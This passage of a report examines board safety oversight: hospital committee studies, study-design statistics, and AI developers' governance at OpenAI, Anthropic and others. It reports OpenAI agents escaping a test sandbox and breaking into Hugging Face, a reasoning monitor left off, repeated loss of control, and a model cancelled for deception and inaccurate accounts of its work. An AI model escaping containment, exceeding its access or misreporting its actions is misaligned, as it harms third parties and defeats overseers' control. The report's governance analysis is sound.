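Hospitals with a quality committee had a mortality score about a fifth lower, a much bigger difference than any of the company studies found for injuries. But the first four practices are all associated with similar scores, probably because boards that do one of them tend to do the others. The committee may therefore be a sign of a well-run hospital rather than the cause of the lower score. The last practice, which is the most like learning from accidents, had no significant association with either score.

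Later research supports the association but doesn't explain it. A study of 445 hospitals recommended that boards consider forming a quality committee, according to ECRI's *Study Examines Hospital Governing Board Practices That Improve Quality of Care* (2012). In England, 132 of 171 board chairs answered a survey by Jha and colleagues. The English chairs had more expertise in quality than American chairs and spent more of their time on it, but their engagement was generally less closely linked to their hospitals' results. One possible reason is that English boards differ less from one another, which makes any effect harder to see. Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were.

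*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) used survey data from both countries and covered managers as well as boards. This improves on studying boards alone, because a board can affect patients only through the people who run the wards. A European study, *Is having quality as an item on the executive board agenda associated*, linked board discussions of quality to the quality management systems hospitals had in place. Such systems can exist on paper without improving safety, as Boeing's safety management system did.

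### How the figures can mislead

Companies often look for safety expertise after an accident, as BP and Boeing did. A company that normally has 10 serious incidents a year might have 16 in a bad year and then appoint an expert. If incidents return to 10, the expert will appear to have prevented six, even if they did nothing. Comparing different companies at a single date can instead understate the benefit of experts, because the companies that have just appointed them may have the worst records. Comparing each company with itself over time removes lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't correct for the return to normal after a bad year.

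Better reporting can also make a successful director look like a failure. If a plant has 100 incidents and staff report half of them, its records show 50. If a new director then persuades managers to stop punishing people who speak up, staff might report 75%. Even if the true number of incidents falls by 20%, to 80, the records will show 60, which is a 20% increase.

Product recalls are ambiguous in the same way, because a recall reveals a defect but also protects customers from it. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* therefore measured delay as well as the number of recalls, using 4,271 recalls by 92 makers of medical products from 2002 to 2013. Friedman reported in *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* that companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards. Safety researchers could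 similarly measure how long companies take to fix a reported hazard.

Another risk is that the studies by Chu and colleagues and by Bentley and colleagues relied on injury figures that companies chose to disclose, much as Britain's surveys relied on what directors said about themselves. Companies that publish injury rates may differ from those that don't, and the injury analysis by Chu and colleagues uses only about 7% of their full sample. Guo and Wang's result on safety violations is useful because it doesn't depend on companies counting their own injuries.

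Companies that form a committee also tend to make other changes. In the year after forming one, the companies that Chu and colleagues studied had more social and environmental policies, staff training and executive pay targets. The researchers think the committees probably had their effect through these measures. But a new chief executive could have introduced both the measures and the committee, and Chu and colleagues concede that the committee may be part of a wider strategy. Regulation also makes a committee's effect harder to isolate. For example, BP's serious process safety events fell while the company was under several kinds of outside supervision.

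### From injuries to disasters

None of these studies measured explosions, airplane crashes or other industrial disasters, and BP's history shows why their injury results don't easily apply to such events. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Safety in the Boardroom* reports that the rate of recordable injuries has declined across industries, while the fatality rate has barely changed in more than a decade. It rejects the old idea that minor injuries and deaths occur in fixed ratios. A board could therefore achieve the 9% reduction that Guo and Wang found without making a catastrophe any less likely.

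Disasters are also so rare that a study needs a very large sample. Suppose that major accidents strike 2% of companies a year, and that an expert director halves the risk to 1%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and they accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. The number of company-years they need in each group, n, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

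Here p₁ is the yearly risk of an accident without an expert and p₂ is the risk with one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With risks of 0.02 and 0.01, the term in square brackets is 0.0295 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each group needs about 2,300 company-years. Researchers would then expect roughly 46 accidents in the group without experts and 23 in the group with them.

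This calculation assumes that each company-year is separate evidence. But a company keeps much of the same equipment, management and habits from one year to the next, so ten years at one refinery provide less evidence than one year at each of ten refineries. To correct for this, researchers multiply the required sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of years per company and ρ measures how alike those years are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten years per company and a modest ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, and the study needs about 3,400 company-years in each group, or 340 companies. If ρ is 0.2, it needs about 6,500 company-years in each group.

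Halving the risk is also an optimistic assumption. The table shows what happens with smaller effects or rarer accidents.

| Yearly risk without an expert | Yearly risk with an expert | Company-years per group | After correcting for clustering (10 years each, ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 3,400 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 15,600 |
| 2% | 1.82% (a 9% reduction) | 91,000 | 132,000 |
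| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 | 34,100 |

The sample assembled by Chu and colleagues includes 2,934 company-years with a social responsibility committee and more than 10,000 without one in oil, gas and coal, chemicals, and utilities. If researchers matched these to accident records, they could probably detect a halving of a 2% risk, but not a 9% reduction. The large comparison group would partly make up for the smaller group with committees. Researchers would be testing social responsibility committees rather than safety experts on boards, because companies with a real safety expert on the board are harder to identify and probably much rarer.

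A small study that finds no significant effect on disasters would therefore prove very little, because it could get that result even if the expert prevented a quarter of all accidents.

### Designs that would do better

A legal mandate is most useful to researchers when it requires some companies to change their boards but exempts similar ones. India's 2013 law required a social responsibility committee only at companies above certain financial thresholds. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below a threshold, before and after the law took effect, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. A law requiring safety experts on the boards of hazardous companies above a certain size would allow the same test. California's rule is less useful because it covers so few utilities.

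The effects of a mandate can be hard to isolate because governments often introduce several rules at once, and some companies may stay just below the threshold to avoid them. Results from one country also may not apply in another. A study of board gender quotas in 48 countries, included in the Lloyd's Register Foundation's review, found that their effect on workplace safety varied with national legal systems and the presence of unions.

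Researchers could also study unexpected deaths of directors. If a safety expert dies in a car crash, the vacancy is unlikely to be a response to the company's accident record. Researchers could compare safety at these companies afterward with safety at companies that suddenly lost a director with a different background, to account for the general disruption of losing a colleague. The main problem is that the sample would be small, because few boards have safety experts and fewer lose one suddenly. The company may also appoint a replacement before conditions at the plant have time to change.

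A trial would give the clearest answer. A regulator or insurer could offer trained safety directors to willing companies and choose by lottery which get one first. Companies still waiting would be the comparison group, and the lottery would rule out greater commitment to safety as the reason for any difference.

Researchers would learn more quickly from overdue inspections, repeated audit findings and Tier 1 and Tier 2 events than from disasters, which are much rarer. They would still need to observe what the director does. For *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* (2017), Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues studied 15 English healthcare organisations over 30 months, watching 60 hours of board meetings and interviewing 65 board members. With similar access to industrial companies, researchers could see whether a safety expert had changed a decision, which none of the large samples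 can show.

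## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Outsiders rarely find out whether a board safety committee has changed a decision. OpenAI is a partial exception, because the chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) said under oath that the committee had delayed new AI models. The SSC can also halt a model's release, a much stronger power than advising the board. In July 2026, almost two years after the committee gained the power to delay releases, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test.

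### From advisory group to independent committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. After ChatGPT turned it into a large business, critics accused it of rushing products to market, and internal disagreements led to the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024. Six of its nine original members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. They were Altman and five other employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. The other three were outside directors, including the board's chairman, Bret Taylor. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June.

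In August the board added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter studies how to make AI systems robust, and in 2023 his team developed automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards, according to OpenAI (2024). The CSB had wanted BP to appoint a director with this kind of direct knowledge of the company's main hazard. Kolter was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up.

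OpenAI restructured the committee as a result of its 90-day review. In September, Kolter became chair of the new, independent committee. Its other members were Nakasone; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promised that managers would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

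This made the committee more independent but less well informed. The heads of security and safety systems had learned about problems by running their departments. Kolter and the other outside directors would have to rely on briefings, much as BP's directors did.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI later wanted a corporate structure that would make raising money easier. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated, and in October 2025 they allowed the change with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose). California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

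Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, counts 20 concessions. The SSC became a committee of the Foundation's board, with three powers over the company:

- It oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
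- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release if necessary.

The power to halt a release applies only when a product is about to launch. The approval right could also cover earlier work, such as how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements still made those powers more secure. OpenAI's board had created the committee and could presumably have weakened it, but since October 2025 the board would have to break or renegotiate agreements with two states to do so.

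The attorneys general also changed the duties of the company's own directors. On safety and security, these directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. That addresses a problem from the Massey case, where investors' interests did not always favour safety. But directors first have to recognise that a decision concerns safety, and a launch date or a computing budget can look like an ordinary business matter.

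### Why the chair has no seat on the company's board

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have duties to the mission and, on most subjects, to investors. The agreements require the SSC's chair to sit only on the Foundation's board. As chair, Kolter therefore has no duty to the company's investors when a safety decision would cost them money.

The agreements give Kolter, the committee's chair, "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information the board receives about AI safety decisions. Kolter can hear managers' arguments but cannot vote with the company's directors. The lack of a vote matters little, because the committee gets its power from the agreements and its contract with the company.

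The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, an observer learns only what managers tell the board and would miss anything they leave out. Second, Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. A delay that hurts OpenAI's business would leave the Foundation less money for its charitable work, so even a director with no duty to investors has some reason to hesitate to call for one.

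When O'Brien described the committee in November 2025, the rule covered only Kolter, one of its four members. The other three sat on both boards and could presumably have outvoted him.

### Two formal requests for delay

In that 2025 article, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had also delayed a model by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

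Kolter's testimony is more direct evidence than BP, Exxon or Boeing ever published. He was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath and claimed only two formal delays. The testimony, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether OpenAI made them safer during the delays. A delay could have been a three-day wait for a missing test result or two months of retraining.

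The informal delays may have mattered more than the formal ones. Managers who know the committee will ask for certain tests have a reason to run them early, so the committee never has to request them formally.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee's judgement, or that the committee never asked for anything very expensive. In both the interview and the testimony, Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the agreements allow the committee to require them. The committee doesn't seem to have needed to overrule an unwilling chief executive yet.

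### What the committee could have known about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents that could take many steps without a person directing each one. They escaped from the closed test environment and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained passwords and some private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

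The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 27 June alert, which appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees signs that agents are communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
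| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI opens a security investigation, makes repairs and later restarts the tests |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | Investigators connect that activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
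| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI took nine days to realise that its models were attacking Hugging Face. Another team had seen unauthorised communication in May, but the leaders handling the July outage either did not know about it or did not understand its significance. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It had an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

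The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But OpenAI said in August that its own alert had detected the attack and that it then notified Hugging Face. If the August account is right, OpenAI's monitoring worked, though very late. Under California's version, OpenAI depended on the victim to tell it.

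OpenAI's August account does not mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. It's quite possible that nobody had. OpenAI had promised in 2024 to brief the committee before major releases, but the research model responsible for most of the attack was for internal use only, so a committee that concentrated on upcoming launches might never have discussed it. Managers may also have been unable to pass on a warning because they had not heard or understood it themselves.

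That is only a partial excuse, because the agreements cover the development of models as well as their release. The committee could have asked for a regular list of every time a model broke its restrictions during testing. The oil industry's Tier 3 indicators, which record near misses, serve a similar purpose. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the list would have had many entries, though the complaint's opening does not date the cases and they may not all have happened before July.

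On 24 July OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing its review of the incident. The company published a technical report a month later, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day. This response was more open than BP's or Boeing's in the first weeks after their accidents, but it is still unclear what the committee's oversight involved. The committee might have chosen the outside investigators and questioned the staff who let the tests continue, or it might only have received a briefing.

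OpenAI has since introduced stricter rules. Staff must pause a test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was false. OpenAI's summary covers which teams have to respond and who can stop or restart a test, but it does not say when anyone must inform the SSC.

### Who stopped the Astra models

OpenAI slowed or cancelled work on several models in the months after the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August it revealed that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): the breach, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could carry out cyberattacks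 dangerous enough to reach "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety rules.

By September OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Neither announcement mentions the SSC.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done.

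Stanciuc does not report who formally made the decision. Management probably did, since Jain is a manager and explained it in terms of the company's own standards rather than a demand from the board. The SSC may have asked for the cancellation privately or approved it, but there is no public evidence of either.

If managers did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra on their own, that may be better for safety than a committee halting it at the last minute. Managers see test results first and can act within hours. They may also have known that the SSC would not approve the model. But they had other reasons to be cautious that autumn, with state officials investigating the breach and OpenAI preparing to go public. BP and Boeing also changed fastest when under outside pressure.

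### The critics' case

In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain, which Calvin helped write, found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired staff to make grants but had no chief executive. Kolter and the other committee members serve part-time.

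The committee's lack of staff is the critics' most important complaint. OpenAI's models can do a great deal between committee meetings, and directors without staff have to rely on summaries from the managers they oversee. Even BP's safety committee had part-time help from an outside refinery expert. The agreements require the company to give the OpenAI Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, so the SSC has a strong basis for requesting staff.

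Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". This was a reasonable answer about research, since the SSC does not need its own laboratory, but it left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety work.

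The critics also object to the overlapping boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published in October 2026. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members, owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. These ties make it harder to be confident that directors would not put money before safety, though they do not prove that any director has done so.

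Finally, OpenAI has not disclosed the extent of the SSC's powers. It has published neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the board resolution that defines its authority. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI can reasonably keep details of a model's weaknesses secret because they could help attackers, but that does not justify keeping the committee's powers secret.

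The table gives Not For Private Gain's verdict in September 2026 on the terms that matter most to the SSC.

| Term of the agreements | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The SSC can approve the company's safety actions | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| The chair sits only on the Foundation's board | Presumed compliant | Kolter still held the post |
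| Company directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
| The company provides staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No visible oversight staff |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | The deadline was late October |

The fourth verdict is the weakest because the breach is poor evidence of what the directors considered. A company can have a serious accident even if its directors think only about safety.

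The critics have a stronger case about the Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the SSC would approve its safety framework. The current version dates from April 2025, although OpenAI had said it would review the rules at least once a year. This version does not mention the committee's power to stop a release, and it does not set out safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to add those safeguards before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. The company said in August that it would revise the framework. The SSC could have insisted on a revision earlier, even without knowing about the warnings from May and June.

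OpenAI has replied in general terms. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes seriously the problem of models acting against its instructions, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. He also said that every major AI laboratory faced the same challenge. He was responding to California's lawsuit rather than to Not For Private Gain, and did not address the committee's staff or the scope of its powers. OpenAI responded more directly to the complaint about overlapping boards by appointing another director.

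### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

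The committee now has two specialists in the hazard it oversees. Christiano used to work for OpenAI, so he is not a complete outsider, but he left five years before joining the board and has publicly worried about the industry's direction.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave his subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI as 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views has reason to ask for delays. Christiano also wrote that by joining he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by results that outsiders can check.

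Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced AI models. In a note to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation says that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals apply to his government work and don't limit his work on the SSC. They prevent him from testing OpenAI's models for the government while helping to oversee the company, but the government also loses one of its leading experts for tests of every developer's models.

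### Whether bad news can reach the directors

Two specialists will ask better questions than one, but they still need employees willing to answer. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The three then wrote to the SSC and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

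The dispute was partly about the dismissed employees' contacts with people outside the company. They denied leaking information to a news outlet and said they had followed the company's rules at the time. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But the SSC has an interest in what happened, whoever was right, because bad news may not reach directors if employees are afraid to report it, as at BP and Boeing.

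OpenAI has also split up a team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved its work into the teams that build them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* presents the argument that a central team's warnings can go unread, while specialists who work beside engineers can get problems fixed. But the Baker Panel found that specialists scattered across many departments at BP had little influence. The SSC has a particular reason to prefer a central team, because a few part-time directors can question one team leader much more easily than a dozen leaders.

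Outside experts could make up for some of this. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could do for the SSC what Duane Wilson did for BP's safety committee, provided they report to the directors as well as to the managers whose work they check.

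### The lawsuit, the missing report and the stock offering

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessors. Bonta, who had negotiated the 2025 agreement, accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and asked a court to order changes to its practices. He also sued the Foundation, the SSC's parent organisation, which is therefore a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee. This could make the directors more demanding, but it could also make them reluctant to put criticism in writing, in case the state obtains it.

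The agreements require the company to report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since. As publicly described, the requirement does not oblige the company to discuss the SSC, but the report would be a natural place to say how often the committee had intervened and what staff it had.

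The stock offering could affect the committee for longer. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that the filing was confidential, so the public cannot tell from it whether the offering's terms would affect the SSC. The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from a special class of shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that can elect directors, and the Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to any reduction in its own rights.

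The SSC's right to approve safety decisions comes from the unpublished contract instead. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right will remain after the offering. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI tried to remove it. The company and the Foundation, whose directors are mostly the same people, could also agree to interpret "safety and security" more narrowly once public shareholders are watching the share price. Outsiders would have no way of noticing, because they can't read the contract.

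## Other AI developers, the law and the case for borrowing the model

OpenAI's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies mainly on an outside trust that chooses most of its directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its filings describe in some detail who controls the company.

### A trust that picks directors

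Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, describes two special classes of stock that divide control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one class, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class gives its holders a share of the profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

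The Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic says they choose their own successors after consulting it.

This gives the Trust more power than a designated safety director, who has one vote and can always be outvoted. Massey's safety committee could not remove Don Blankenship, but a board majority chosen by the Trust could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The Trust's power works slowly, though. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who objected to a release planned for the next morning could advise against it or start replacing directors, but customers would probably be using the model before the new directors took their seats.

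The Trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Trust fully controls only three of its four seats. When it fills the fourth, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on the nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board.

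In October one of the Trust's seats was vacant, so its directors made up half the board. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The vacancy therefore moved the deciding vote from the Trust to the chief executive it was supposed to check.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

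Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and, according to Anthropic, has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines. His experience with regulators who demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale is useful for this job. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and later worked in the White House. Neither has made a career in AI safety. Like Skip Bowman at BP and John Richardson at Boeing, they come from outside the industry. Dario Amodei, who also sits on the board, is an AI researcher, but he runs the company that the committee oversees.

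The committee helps oversee safety and security, but managers normally decide on releases. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and a manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model's risk assessment and plan are good enough. However, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an account of an earlier version by the research group GovAI, says this requirement applies when a decision rests "partly" on that argument.

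Anthropic sensibly applies the veto to the argument that a rival's model is just as dangerous, because almost any developer can make that claim. But managers write the risk report, so they have the first say on whether it relies on that argument. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees some means of checking. They can request an outside review of a risk report, they must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. BP's board had to hire Duane Wilson to get a comparable second opinion.

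Outside this exception, it is unclear who would win a dispute. Kevin Frazier, who directs a University of Texas programme on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on releases. OpenAI's committee has clearer authority over releases.

The trustees' backgrounds matter too, since they choose the directors. Kahn (2026) reported the newest appointment in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The other trustees then were a global health expert, a national security expert and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That seems fair, although people with these backgrounds may be better than a machine learning specialist at noticing when managers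 are avoiding a question.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

In 2025 the larger technology companies Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) had no board committee devoted to AI safety. Microsoft came closest, with a committee on environmental, social and public policy that covered responsible AI alongside subjects such as human rights. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee dealt with risk in general. In 2024 some Alphabet shareholders proposed adding AI to that committee's charter, but the board opposed the proposal and it failed. Meta had one committee for audit and risk and another for privacy and product compliance.

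Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had no independent directors known mainly for work on AI safety, though Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, is an eminent computer scientist. All three also left release decisions to managers. In the safety frameworks they published or updated in 2025, Google DeepMind referred its most worrying results to internal councils, Microsoft to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta to a group of senior decision-makers.

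These companies have many other products, so their directors have more demands on their attention than Anthropic's do. That helps explain the arrangement but does little to justify it, because a model is no safer when its developer also sells advertising or office software. Investors would find it hard to force a change at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders hold most of the votes. The New York pension funds had little leverage over Exxon in 1989, but no single shareholder there could outvote everyone else.

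Elon Musk's control of SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, is stronger still. When SpaceX went public in June, Musk was to be its chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82% of the votes, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). A safety committee could still give Musk useful advice, but it could not stop a release he wanted, because its members would need his votes to stay on the board.

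### What the rules ask of a board

The European Union, California and New York have all written rules on how AI developers govern themselves, but none of them requires a board to include a safety expert.

The EU's rules are the most specific about boards. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must divide responsibility for systemic risks (large-scale harms such as a major cyberattack) between several levels of the organisation. They can meet the oversight requirement by assigning the job to a committee of the supervisory part of their management body, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Smaller companies may give it to an individual director, which comes close to Britain's named safety director. The Code also calls for a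 senior executive to monitor these risks without running the business that creates them. The Baker Panel had found that nobody in such a position took part in the discussions that shaped BP's American refineries.

The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act but can do so in another way.

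California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. A developer could meet the governance requirement by describing a committee of managers. The law's less noticed rules on employee reports may help directors more. Large developers must let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and at least every quarter must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. At Pike River and Boeing, workers' warnings often stopped with their managers, and these rules give workers a way to get such warnings to the board.

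A developer that breaks its own framework faces a small penalty, a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, including the requirement to publish a framework, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Both laws let AI companies decide who sits on their boards. California is stricter about the boards of power companies, which need a committee whose members have relevant safety experience to get a wildfire certificate.

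### Whether shareholders could sue

Delaware's duty of oversight could require more of directors than any of these rules. Miriam Vogel and Robert Eccles argued in *Board Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (2022) that directors' responsibilities extend to AI. The argument is strongest for a company like Anthropic. Blue Bell's directors had to monitor food safety because the company sold only ice cream, and Anthropic sells little besides AI. Anthropic's directors would also struggle to claim that nobody had warned them, since the company's prospectus lists dangers of the technology.

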